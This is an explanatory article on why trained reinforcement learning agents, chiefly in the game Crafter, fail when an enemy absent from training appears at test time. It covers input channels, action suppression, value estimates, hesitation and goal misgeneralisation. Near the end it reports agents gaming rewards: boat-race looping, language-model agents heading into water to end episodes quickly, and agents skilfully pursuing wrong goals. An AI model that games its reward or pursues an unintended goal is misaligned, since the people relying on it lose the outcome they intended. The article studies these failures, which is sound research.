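# How a trained reinforcement learning agent fails when a new enemy appears at test time

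## What changes when a trained agent meets an enemy it has never seen?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Much of the research uses games because they provide endless practice and a score. An agent can play a game well and still fail when the game changes. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang et al., 2023) describes agents that do badly after even slight changes, and notes that much of the field tests an agent only in the environment where it trained. One of the harsher changes is a new enemy, meaning something that moves or acts in the game, harms the agent, and never appeared in training.

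Dou, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *DSADF*, tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in the style of Minecraft. They trained an agent on four jobs: mining iron, making a wooden sword, cutting down trees and attacking a cow. They later tested it in a world with zombies, which they say had never appeared during training. The plain reinforcement learning agent succeeded in 72% to 92% of runs on the four familiar jobs, but in none of the runs with zombies.

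That zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same agent also scored zero on two other unfamiliar, many-step tasks. When a vision-language model (a large network trained on images and text) split the zombie task into short steps, the agent finished it in 67% of runs and survived in 79%. The length of the task therefore probably explains a good part of the failure. Dou and colleagues report no survival rates for the other two tasks or for the unaided agent on the zombie task, so we don't know how often zombies killed it. The case is still relevant because the agent trained with wood, iron and cows, then faced zombies in the test.

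### The rules of Crafter

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced the game Crafter. Crafter generates a new map of 64 by 64 cells for every episode, with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves. An episode is one run of the game, ending in death, success or a time limit. In standard Crafter, it ends when the agent's health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps.

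At each step the agent receives a small colour image as its observation. The image shows a window of cells centred on the agent, 9 wide and 7 high. Below the window, the image shows the agent's health, food, water and rest, along with whatever it carries. The agent then takes one of 17 actions. Four move it, one interacts with whatever is in front of it, one puts it to sleep, one does nothing, and the other ten place objects or make tools.

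Health has a maximum of 9 points. It drops when the agent runs out of food, water or rest, or when monsters hurt it, and recovers when the agent is well supplied. Zombies live on grassland. At night the game spawns more of them and makes the agent's view narrower and noisier. Skeletons live in caves, where they keep their distance and shoot arrows. Sleeping agents take extra damage, and *CrafterDojo* (2025) describes an expert agent that builds a shelter on water before it sleeps.

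The reward is the number the game gives the agent after each action, and the return is the sum of rewards over an episode. Crafter has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, making a pickaxe or defeating a zombie. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, plus 0.1 for every health point it regains and minus 0.1 for every health point it loses. Human experts averaged a return of 14.3.

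Crafter has no separate penalty for death. An agent that falls from full health to zero loses 0.9 reward, which is less than it gains from a single achievement. An early death lowers the return mainly by preventing further achievements, so once none are within reach, dying makes almost no difference. In *CrafterDojo*, the expert's episodes ended early once it could unlock nothing more, but with an added death penalty it lived longer and scored higher. Return in Crafter is therefore a rather poor measure of how well an agent stays alive.

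A policy is the rule that turns an agent's observations into probabilities over its actions. Dou and colleagues used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow each available action. The policy then favours the action with the highest estimate. Training adjusts the network's weights so that these choices bring in more reward. When training stops, the policy is frozen, meaning its weights no longer change. A zero-shot test puts a frozen policy into a changed environment without training it there.

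### Contexts: one game, many worlds

The standard mathematical description of this setup is the Markov decision process, which Kirk and colleagues write as a tuple M = (S, A, R, T, p). S is the set of possible states of the world, and A is the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. p is the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a | s) assigns a probability to each action in each state, and the aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

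An agent in Crafter does not see the full state of the game, because its window covers only 63 of the map's 4,096 cells. Researchers call such games partially observable. Their formal description adds a set of observations O and a function φ that maps each state to what the agent observes, and the policy must choose actions from observations alone.

One such process describes one world, and a new enemy needs at least two: the world of training and the world of the test. The contextual Markov decision process adds a context c, a value that selects the environment. The context stays fixed during an episode. It can affect the starting states, the transitions, the rewards and the observation function, and the only thing it leaves alone is the set of actions. Training draws its contexts from a set C_train and the test draws from C_test. The quantity to maximise is

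J(π) = the expected return of π, averaged over the contexts in C_test,

although the agent has practised only on C_train. Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the situations of training and those of the test, and a situation that training never or hardly ever produced is out-of-distribution (OOD).

A context can be as simple as a single numerical setting. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a zombie setting for Crafter in which 0 removes all zombies, 1 keeps the usual population and 2 doubles the target population. The paper's agents are language models that write small reusable programs, so its results do not apply to trained policies, but the setting could be used to test one. A policy trained at 0 and tested at 1 would meet the zombie as a new enemy. Standard Crafter has no such setting. Its context is a random seed, so Kirk and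 colleagues list the game as one that varies only the state. Holding back some seeds for the test gives the agent new maps with the same creatures.

The fixed set of actions affects how prepared an agent is to fight a new enemy. In Hafner's Crafter, the agent hits cows and zombies with the same action, which interacts with whatever is in front of it. An agent that has learned to hunt cows can therefore already perform the action needed to fight a zombie, and lacks only the link between seeing a zombie and taking that action. Dou and colleagues instead define each action by a verb and a noun, so attacking a cow and attacking a zombie are different actions, and the agent had no use for the second during training in a world without zombies.

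### Five changes that people lump together

In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) criticize papers for claiming robustness to "distributional shift" after testing only one or two changes. They divide a single step of interaction into five components that can change: the starting states, the observations, how the policy's choices are carried out, the transitions and the rewards. In published benchmarks and in their own small grid worlds, the ranking of methods depended on which component had changed, so a good result under one change is no evidence about the others.

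The complaint applies fairly strongly to enemies, because few tests withhold an enemy entirely. Most change something about an enemy the agent already knows. The table sorts these changes by their effects on observations, dynamics (the transitions, or how the world moves and reacts) and rewards.

| Change | Observations | Dynamics | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar enemy, new look | Change | Same | Same |
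| More of a familiar enemy | Familiar images, unfamiliar crowds | Same rules for each enemy, but more of them appear | Same rule, more frequent losses |
| Familiar enemy, new behaviour | Same at first sight | Change | Same rule, unless contact now does more harm |
| New combination of familiar elements | Each part familiar, the scene new | Same rules for each part, new joint effects | Same |
| Wholly new enemy | Change | Change | New losses, sometimes new gains |

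*Online Prototype Alignment for Few-shot Policy Transfer* (2023) changes only how things look in the game Crafter. It replaces the images of zombies, skeletons, cows, trees, stone and coal with icons from another game, NetHack. If the policy could recognise the new icon as a zombie, it could act exactly as before, so the only difficulty is recognition.

A test can increase the number of enemies without changing the enemies themselves, for example by doubling the zombies. Kirk and colleagues treat the number of entities as an ordered factor, so testing with more enemies than the agent met in training is extrapolation. The CrafterOOD tests in *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game* (2022) cover both this change and recoloured monsters.

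*New behaviour.* In one of the grid worlds of Wibowo and colleagues, obstacles that stood still during training begin to move. A single frame looks just as it did in training, so the agent can't tell from it that the right response has changed. The agents keep learning after the change, so the experiment measures recovery as well as the initial drop in performance and is not a zero-shot test.

*New combinations.* *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks* (Obelisk Team, 2025) gives the clearest example. Its simplified version of Crafter contains zombies that follow the agent, "angels" that kill zombies on contact, and single-use "killer blocks" that can destroy a creature or a door. Training levels may contain any of these, but never all three together. The test level puts the agent in the open with several zombies and one killer block, next to two closed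 rooms, one holding a cow and the other holding angels. If the agent uses the block on a zombie, it is left unarmed against the rest, so it should instead break the door of the angels' room and let them out. The agent had the chance to learn every fact this plan requires during training, but was never in a situation that called for the plan. Kirk and colleagues would call this combinatorial interpolation, because each factor takes a value seen in training but the combination is new.

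*A wholly new enemy.* Here the agent has no experience of the individual parts either. Enemy types have no natural order, so a zombie does not lie between a cow and a skeleton. For unordered factors like this, Kirk and colleagues count only the values that occurred in training as inside the training range, so a new type always falls outside it. This can be easy to miss when a numerical setting controls how many zombies appear. Raising it from 0 to 1 is the same size of change as raising it from 1 to 2, but the first introduces a creature the policy has never met, while the second adds more of a creature it has met many times.

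A policy trained on no transitions with a zombie faces the same problem whether the zombie changes the game's dynamics or only makes new states reachable. The second description is fair if the game's code contained the rules for zombies all along. Whether the reward function changes also depends on how the game is written. In Crafter, the rule of 0.1 per health point stays in force, and the zombie adds a new way to lose points and an achievement for defeating it. The Obelisk Team's game attaches a negative reward to the zombie's touch itself, so introducing the zombie there would add a term to the reward function.

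### What separates an enemy from a wall

A lot of work on distribution shift deals with stationary obstacles. In the lava world of *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an agent learns to cross a bridge over lava and is then tested with the bridge shifted by one cell. An agent that repeats its old route walks into the lava. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places new obstacles across the route that was best in training, and some of its agents get stuck in a loop.

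Lava is as deadly as any zombie, but an agent beside lava is safe as long as it stands still, and an agent circling in front of a wall loses only time. A zombie that follows the agent can reach it even if it stands still, and Crafter's small field of view gives the agent little time to react. If a creature appears at the edge of the view and walks straight at a motionless agent, one cell per step, it is next to the agent after three steps from the side, or two from above or below. An agent that hesitates then loses health, whereas hesitating in front of a new texture or a new wall would be harmless.

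Death also limits what the agent can learn about a new enemy. Even with frozen weights, an agent can adapt within an episode if its policy depends on the episode's whole history, which Kirk and colleagues allow. A network with memory could in principle detect that its health fell after it touched a zombie, and then avoid the zombie. To do so, the agent must survive the first contact with enough health left to use the information. If a zombie kills an agent during training, the next episode starts with slightly better weights, but in a zero-shot test it starts with the same weights and an empty memory, so anything the agent learned about the zombie is lost.

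## Why does the policy choose badly?

A frozen policy must still choose an action from each observation when it meets its first zombie. Researchers knew before Crafter that unfamiliar observations can make a policy choose badly. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained deep Q-networks on Amidar, an Atari game that resembles Pac-Man. The player walks along a grid of lines and earns reward the first time it covers each of the 88 segments. Five enemies move along the same grid, and touching one ends the episode.

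Witty and colleagues sorted the game's states by how an agent can reach them. On-policy states are the ones it reaches by following its own policy from the start of the game. Off-policy states can be reached only by following a different policy. Unreachable states are legal positions that no policy leads to, so an experimenter has to edit the game to produce them. If the game's rules covered zombies all along, adding one to a world that had none during training puts the agent in an unreachable state. Witty and colleagues treat a change to the rules as a separate problem, transfer learning.

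The researchers wrote their own version of Amidar and changed one thing at a time to produce unreachable states. They removed between one and four enemies, moved one enemy up to 20 steps along its path, added a line segment, filled in up to four segments before play began, or started the player somewhere else, but they never added an enemy. In one example, filling a single segment cut the agent's reward by an order of magnitude, although it left the agent no further from finishing the level. Filled segments and new starting positions hurt the agent's performance most. After these changes, the agent mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before it had covered any segment.

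Filling segments or randomising the starting position did not make the game much harder. Agents trained with filled segments reached 77% of the original agent's normal reward, and agents trained with random starting positions reached 90%. Agents trained with enemies missing reached only 14%, which is odd for a game with fewer enemies and makes the removal test hard to interpret. Amidar also starts from the same position every time and involves no chance, so an agent can score well by repeating one memorised route. Crafter's new maps prevent that, so the drops in Amidar are a poor guide to the size of drops in Crafter.

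A policy can fail in states it has never visited, but we can't tell from the rewards alone which part of its calculation fails. When the enemy is new, the error can start at the input.

### An input that was always zero

To save time, some experiments give the agent the map as numbers instead of an image. *Craftax* (2024) introduced a faster environment similar to Crafter, whose main observation describes each map square with three lists of zeros and ones, for the block, the item and the creature. The creature list has 36 entries, one per type, and an entry is 1 when a creature of that type is in the square. Each entry is an input channel, so if there are no zombies in training, the zombie channel stays at 0 in every square throughout training.

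The first layer of the network multiplies each input x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weight using the gradient

∂L/∂w_i = δ · x_i,

where L is the training loss and δ is the error signal that reaches that unit of the network. If x_i is always 0, the gradient is always 0, and the weight keeps the random value it had before training. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, describe a more general version of this in theory: large networks contain a "frozen subspace" of weights in which gradient descent does no learning. They also found that low error on new data requires small initial weights.

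Many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each update. Nothing counters the shrinkage of an unused weight, so after T updates it is

w_T = w_0 × (1 − η₁λ) × (1 − η₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ),

where η is the learning rate at each update and λ is the strength of the decay. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) describes the effect in language models, which often keep a separate row of input weights for every token (a word or piece of a word). Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, measured it. In the language model OLMoE-1B-7B they found 251 tokens with rows close to zero, and none of the 251 occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the model's training text. Nearly all of those rows had shrunk to a length of about 3 × 10⁻¹², as the formula predicts. The rows of tokens that did occur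 measured between 0.11 and 0.60.

How much weight decay shrinks a game agent's weights depends on the settings. With a learning rate of 0.0002 and a decay strength of 0.01, a million updates would leave about 14% of the original weight. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) lists no weight decay for its Crafter agent, so a channel that stayed at zero throughout training would keep its random initial weights.

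A small example shows what the two cases do to behaviour. Suppose a policy chooses between walking on towards a tree and turning back. The network gives each action a raw score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(a) = e^(z_a) / Σ_b e^(z_b).

Suppose the agent's logits are 2.0 for walking on and 1.0 for turning back, which give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. When a zombie comes into view, its input channel becomes active for the first time, and the channel's random weights send the later layers a value they never received in training. If this lowers the first logit by 1.2, to 0.8, the probability of walking on falls to 0.45 and the probability of turning back rises to 0.55.

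The zombie's danger played no part in this, though it may look like caution. Different random starting weights could have moved the logit by +1.2 instead, and the agent would walk on with probability 0.90. If weight decay has shrunk the weights to almost nothing, the probabilities stay at 0.73 and 0.27 and the agent ignores the zombie, because the input is practically the same as for an empty square of grass.

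The zero gradient follows from algebra, and Liu and colleagues measured the decay in real language models. Applying their result to game agents is an inference. The shift of 1.2 is a made-up figure, and a real shift could be too small to change any decision.

### What image input changes

An agent that learns from images processes a zombie through the same filters as everything else, rather than through a separate input channel for zombies. These filters are small pattern detectors that the network's first layers apply across the whole image. Training without zombies still adjusts them, because they respond to grass, cows and trees. When a zombie appears, it activates whichever filters match its colours and edges, and the policy responds partly as it would to familiar objects with the same features.

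Chance can determine which features an agent relies on. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a small maze game. In one experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels of an image, so an agent could learn to find the line through either. They then offered each agent a green line and a yellow gem. Many agents went for the line and others went for the gem, although their training differed only in the random seed.

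The choice of colour channel explained much, but not all, of the split. In a version with black backgrounds, an agent's preference between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between a yellow gem and a red line. One of 512 agents that had learned to reach a white line did worse than random movement when both test lines had a single colour. These objects were goals, not enemies, so it is an inference that the same luck decides whether an agent treats a zombie as a cow, a tree or nothing in particular.

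In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs became less like the training data, the outputs of networks that label images and texts moved towards one constant answer. That answer was close to the best single answer a network could give without using the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the terms in the network that do not depend on the input dominated the result. The pattern held across eight datasets, with exceptions such as images deliberately altered to fool the network.

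For a game policy, the equivalent of that constant answer would be something like the average mix of actions in training, so the agent would act as if nothing unusual were in view. However, Kang and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning agents, and a zombie changes only a small part of the picture, so the output might not move that far toward the average. In Amidar, at least, the agents did worst in the states whose internal representations lay farthest from anything in training. The network apparently represented those states as different from familiar ones, but this did not help it act well.

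### Actions that never paid off

Even an agent that can tell a zombie from everything else needs a useful response to it. In a world without zombies, nothing rewards the agent for running from a creature or for walling itself in before it sleeps.

Training can also make a useful action less likely than it was at the start. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) studies policy-gradient methods, which raise or lower each action's probability directly, according to the reward it brings. If an action is useless in every state the agent visits, each update lowers its logit there. The network uses the same weights for all states, so the logit also falls in states the agent has not visited, including those where the action is the right one.

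They proved a limit on what survives. For a policy with n actions that all start out equally likely, the probability of the action in the unvisited state after T updates is at most

e^(−K_T) / n.

K_T is a running total. Each update adds the learning rate times the overlap between the network's features in the unvisited state and its features in the visited states. Visited states get more weight if the policy still tries the action often there and loses a lot by taking it. The proof assumes these features stay fixed during training, but in a real network they change. In the paper's experiments, however, features in states where an action was useful often remained strongly correlated with features in states where it was useless.

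In Craftax, the action for going down a staircase works only on a staircase. Its probability started at 1 in 43, about 0.023, and within 50 million frames had fallen below 0.0001 in states where it would have worked. The probability stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames and recovered only once the agent came across staircases often enough to relearn the action, which a frozen policy cannot do when it meets a zombie.

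That experiment had no enemies, so whether its result applies to zombies depends on the game's controls. In Hafner's Crafter, the agent attacks cows and zombies with the same action, so hunting cows keeps that action in use. A separate action for attacking zombies, like the one Dou and colleagues used, is the most likely to be suppressed. However, their agent was a deep Q-network, so the proof, which covers only policy-gradient methods, does not apply to it.

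A common safeguard is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its probabilities spread out. Zabounidis and colleagues show that it puts a floor under the suppressed action, namely

exp(−r_max / (β(1 − γ))),

where r_max is the largest reward, β is the strength of the bonus and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Naderi and colleagues trained their Crafter agent with β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. With a largest reward of about 1, the floor is roughly e^(−10,000). The real probability may well be higher, but the guarantee is worthless.

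The experiments in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggest that exploring the training environments teaches an agent things it can use in new ones. In Amidar, agents that began every training episode with 50 random actions collected almost twice as much reward in the edited games as the standard agent. With one enemy shifted along its path, they performed nearly as well as agents trained in that condition. However, exploration only exposes an agent to what the training environments contain, so it can't provide experience with a new enemy, such as a zombie, that is absent from them.

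### A value estimate with no data on the threat

Errors in a deep Q-network's value estimates directly affect its behaviour. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward will follow from a state, and uses those estimates to improve the policy. Once the policy is frozen, as in a zero-shot test, the critic no longer affects the agent's actions, even if its estimates about zombies are completely wrong.

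Witty and colleagues compared the value that an Amidar agent's network predicted with the reward the agent went on to collect. In the normal game the errors were small and centred on zero, but in off-policy and unreachable states the network always predicted too much. The agent collected less reward when the overestimate was larger.

However, a value function sometimes gives unfamiliar states lower estimates than familiar ones. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) let trained agents take over simulated robots in the middle of other agents' runs. For agents trained with soft actor-critic, another common method, the average estimate on a humanoid robot was 590 in the agents' own familiar states, 305 in unfamiliar states from which they went on to succeed, and 103 in unfamiliar states from which they failed. This doesn't strictly contradict the Amidar result,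 because an estimate can fall a long way and still be too high, but it means a low estimate can sometimes serve as a warning.

Naderi and colleagues trained a PPO agent for 10 billion steps in a fast copy of Crafter. They then changed only one element of a state and recorded how the critic's value estimate changed. In 96% of 3,483 states, the estimate was highest when the agent had both a diamond in view and the iron pickaxe it needs to mine one. Visible cows usually raised the estimate most when the agent was low on both food and health. So with enough data, a critic can learn how an object's value depends on the agent's tools and needs.

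The study does not show how the critic responds to enemies, because none of its tests added or removed a zombie or a skeleton. Even a test with zombies would have measured the response to a familiar enemy, since zombies were present throughout training and the agent defeated a zombie in 98% of episodes.

Two of its findings matter for interpreting an agent's death. The critic relied heavily on the inventory to estimate how much reward was left. Giving an agent a late-game inventory lowered the estimate in both early and late scenes for 89% of the pairs tested. The agent also walked into lava in 69% of its episodes. Lava kills without taking health points first, so it carries no reward penalty under Crafter's rules, and the critic's estimate was negative in 72% of the states just before the fatal step. The agent stopped walking into lava when the researchers added a penalty of 2 for dying.

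If a zombie kills an agent late in an episode, the death is weak evidence that the agent failed to recognise the zombie as a threat.

### One bad step leads to another

A policy learns mainly from the states that its own behaviour leads to. One wrong step near a zombie can leave the agent off its usual route and low on health, in a state it rarely or never practised. Its next choice is then more likely to be wrong too. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent errs in 5% of its steps. It has a 60% chance of getting ten steps in a row right. If unfamiliar states raise the error rate to 30%, that chance drops to 3%.

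Lan and colleagues measured how often agents fail when they start from states that other agents reached. They trained ten agents per method on each of four simulated robots, selected each agent's best runs, and had other agents take over partway through. The robot and its surroundings stayed the same, and the original agents almost never failed from those positions. On the humanoid robot, PPO agents failed in 3.9% of normal runs but in 81.6% of takeovers from other PPO agents. For soft actor-critic, the failure rate rose from 0.9% to 38.0%. Each agent had learned to balance in its own posture, and the states that different agents visited hardly overlapped.

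The damage depends on how forgiving the task is. On a four-legged robot, which is hard to tip over, PPO agents failed in only 3.5% of takeovers from other PPO agents. A Crafter agent can't fall over at all, so drift probably harms it more slowly, through lost health. The takeovers show that unfamiliar states alone can cause failure, but they involved no enemy, so we can only infer that a zombie would lead to failure in the same way. In Amidar, states that the researchers had edited did more harm than states an agent could have drifted into, which suggests that drift adds to the harm a new element does directly.

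### No way to abstain

The final softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the available actions, based only on the differences between their logits. If the zombie lowers both logits in the earlier example by 1.5, from 2.0 and 1.0 to 0.5 and −0.5, the probabilities are still 0.73 and 0.27. A network could score every action much lower than before, and the agent would behave the same way as long as all the scores fell by the same amount. A deep Q-network has the same limitation because it takes the action with the highest value, however low that value is.

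A designer can choose rewards that make a network more cautious on unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues trained image classifiers to predict reward, which was +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With these rewards, abstaining is the best choice for a network that ignores its input. The outputs tend to move towards that choice on unfamiliar images, so the classifiers became more cautious without having trained on such images.

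A classifier can safely abstain on an unfamiliar input, but a zombie can still attack an agent that stands still. A game agent would need a fallback that is safe around an unknown creature, such as backing away, and training would have to make that fallback the default. An agent trained in a world without zombies instead defaults to the actions that brought in wood, food and achievements.

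## When does the agent hesitate, and when does it carry on regardless?

A policy can't abstain, so an agent always does something when an unfamiliar zombie comes into view. Suppose a Crafter agent is walking towards a tree when this happens. It might hesitate, stepping back and forth without reaching the tree, fighting the zombie or getting away from it. It might carry on as if nothing were there, and chop wood while the zombie hits it. It might flee for so long that it never collects the wood. Or it might competently pursue a wrong goal, such as chasing the zombie across the map as if it were a cow.

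All four can produce the same low return, so an experimenter has to look at the agent's movements to tell them apart.

### Measuring hesitation

An agent hesitates when it measurably delays or moves back and forth near the new entity without making progress, fighting or escaping. To measure this, an experimenter first has to define "near". In Crafter, four cells would be a natural choice because the agent sees four cells to either side.

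| Measure | How to compute it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Idle steps | Steps within the set distance that bring no progress on the task, no damage to the enemy and no gain in distance | A safe wait behind a wall also counts |
| Reversals | Share of moves that undo the previous move | Dodging also involves reversals |
| Entropy of the action probabilities | H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), averaged over the steps near the enemy | Misses loops in which the policy is confident at every step |
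| Delay to first response | Steps from the enemy's first appearance to the first attack, retreat or detour | Agents also turn and swerve when no enemy is there |

Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities. It is 0 if one action is certain, 1 bit if two actions are equally likely, and about 4.1 bits if all 17 of Crafter's actions are. *ARB4WM* (2026), a set of attacks on agents that control simulated robots, includes one that only raises the policy's entropy. The rationale is that too much entropy can make a policy indecisive even when its average action is still right.

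Entropy can also describe the actions an agent took. *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectNav* (2021) computes it over a rolling window of ten steps, for agents that search a simulated building for an object. Failed episodes tended to have higher entropy. This can differ from the entropy of the agent's action probabilities. If an agent alternates between stepping left and right, with 99% confidence each time, its action probabilities have an entropy of only 0.08 bits, while its recorded actions have an entropy of 1 bit.

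These numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison. In the boat race of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, agents moved back and forth on a single tile because each clockwise entry earned 3 points. They would score very high on reversals even though they were collecting reward efficiently. In *ViZDoom* (2016), which introduced a research platform based on the shooter Doom, an agent trained to gather health items often turned left and right on the spot, unable to settle on a direction, even though there was no new enemy. Experimenters should therefore also measure the same agent in episodes without the enemy, and count only the increase as a response to it.

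### How a near tie turns into dithering or a loop

In the example from the previous section, a zombie lowered the probability of walking on towards a tree to 0.45 and raised the probability of turning back to 0.55. The agent's next move depends on how it picks an action from these probabilities.

If the agent samples actions according to their probabilities, a near tie makes it move back and forth without getting far. Suppose the probabilities stay at 0.55 for moving away from the tree and 0.45 for moving back toward it for 20 steps. On average, the agent drifts away by 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 cells per step, or two cells in total, and about half its moves (2 × 0.45 × 0.55) undo the one before. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, it would average 18 cells in the same time and reverse on about one move in ten.

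If the agent always takes the most probable action, a probability of 0.55 is enough to make it step back. That may put the zombie out of view. The agent then sees ordinary grass, so it walks forward again and the zombie comes back into view. Without memory, the agent always takes the same action for the same observation, so it can repeat these two steps until the time limit if the creature stays still. A zombie that chases the agent would soon end the loop by reaching it.

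Such loops are a known problem. *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022), which trains networks to solve planning problems, reports one set of results with a rule that stops the agent returning to a state it has already visited, and notes that random noise in the choice of action also helps to avoid cycles. In *Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Observation for General Video Game Playing* (2020), a deep Q-network that always took its top action got trapped in a corner, and sampling its actions instead helped it escape. *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (2020) found that deep Q-learning solved almost none of the test games, and attributes this to always taking the highest-valued move, which magnifies any error in the values.

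Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) trace the problem to the training objective in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. They turned a standard image-labelling task into a game in which the agent guesses the label of a picture of clothing. A right guess ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent loses a point and sees the same picture again. An agent that has learned every training picture never needs a second guess, so it doesn't learn how to make one. On new pictures, their deep Q-network either guessed right at once or repeated the same wrong label at every step. Variants that guessed at random after a mistake, or worked down the list of labels, did equally well in training and better on new pictures.

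They also derived the best policy for an agent that can't remember its earlier guesses. It should choose each label with a probability proportional to √p, where p is the chance that the label is correct. Suppose a picture has a 90% chance of being a shirt and a 10% chance of being a coat. The agent should then guess "shirt" 75% of the time and "coat" 25% of the time, which takes 1.6 guesses on average. An agent that always guesses "shirt" never finishes the 10% of such pictures that are coats.

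Some randomness would therefore help an agent that meets a new enemy, but adding a fixed amount doesn't solve the problem. Ghosh and colleagues proved that general-purpose ways of adding randomness, such as an entropy bonus, can do arbitrarily badly. The right amount depends on how much the agent has learned about the situation from training, and an entropy bonus doesn't adjust for that. Trial and error is also riskier around a zombie than in a labelling game, because a wrong guess can make the agent lose health.

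An agent can also get stuck without a near tie between actions. *Rogue-Gym* (2019) tested an agent trained on only ten levels of a dungeon game. In a dungeon used to test generalisation, the agent gave moving left a probability of 85% on its first move, then got stuck in a passage. It scored 0.6 on average, compared with 503.9 for an agent trained on 40 levels with a technique that limits overfitting. Low entropy at the start of an episode therefore doesn't mean that the agent will perform well.

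### When waiting is sensible

An agent that stops near a threat may be doing the right thing. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) has agents cross a five-by-five grid with one goal and one cell of lava within 50 steps. It treats running out of time in a new grid as an acceptable failure, but stepping into the lava as a catastrophe.

That scoring works because lava doesn't move. Waiting near a zombie helps only if the situation improves in the meantime, such as when the zombie wanders off or the agent finishes a wall. A fair test would compare the agent's health and progress afterwards with those of a copy that kept going without pausing. A pause that left the agent no better off than the copy would count as hesitation, even if it looked careful.

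An experimenter can also misread an agent that walks straight into danger. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained language models on another world from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, an island where the agent must reach a goal without entering the water. The agent loses a point for every step, and entering the water ends the episode. The smaller models learned to head for the water. The paper suggests that they mistook it for the goal, since both end the episode, and that training reinforced the mistake because a quick death loses fewer points than long wandering. In a game with a penalty per step, a new enemy that kills quickly could likewise raise the return of an agent that was getting nowhere, so that an agent that walked up to the enemy and died would score higher than one that survived.

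### Two failures in one lava test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* trained two kinds of agent in a lava world for a million steps, then tested them with a bridge moved by one cell. The agents were Rainbow, an improved deep Q-network, and A2C, a policy-gradient method. In the test, Rainbow averaged a return of −72.5 and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, while others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

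The same small change left some agents stuck while others carried on. The averages don't show how many agents did each, and they may overstate performance because the researchers discarded the worst quarter of their training runs. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* returned to this test in 2026. Language models with no training on the task again scored badly, but after reinforcement learning their validation scores rose closely with their training scores, so the 2017 figures are best read as describing agents of that time.

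Lava was visible during training, so the test provides little evidence about how agents react to a new enemy. No study seems to have measured how often agents hesitate near an enemy that never appeared in training, at least among machine-learning preprints.

### Lost skills and wrong goals

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways an agent can fail after a distribution shift. In a capability failure, the agent no longer does anything sensible. In goal misgeneralisation, it keeps its skills but pursues something other than the intended goal.

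*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes both failures in the same agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully from one penalty to the next, although it could see the penalties. It scored far below zero this way, whereas an agent that stands still or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1.

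Langosco and colleagues turn the distinction into a calculation. They take a recorded path τ and compare how well two kinds of explanation predict it:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

The first, p_agt, adds up the probability of the path over possible goals R, each weighted by a prior η(R). The second does so over "devices" d, which are fixed rules of behaviour with no goal. If the reward is low and p_agt is larger than the second on average, the policy has misgeneralised its goal.

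Langosco and colleagues checked this in a small grid. One policy walked to the place where the goal had been in training, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. Another had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved, and its probability was only 0.07. The same calculation could in principle distinguish an agent that hesitates near a zombie from one that is pursuing the wrong goal, but Langosco and colleagues admit that it quickly becomes impossible to compute in larger games.

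Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They also made the wall at the end passable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, it kept moving right, through the wall. The agent had apparently learned to move right.

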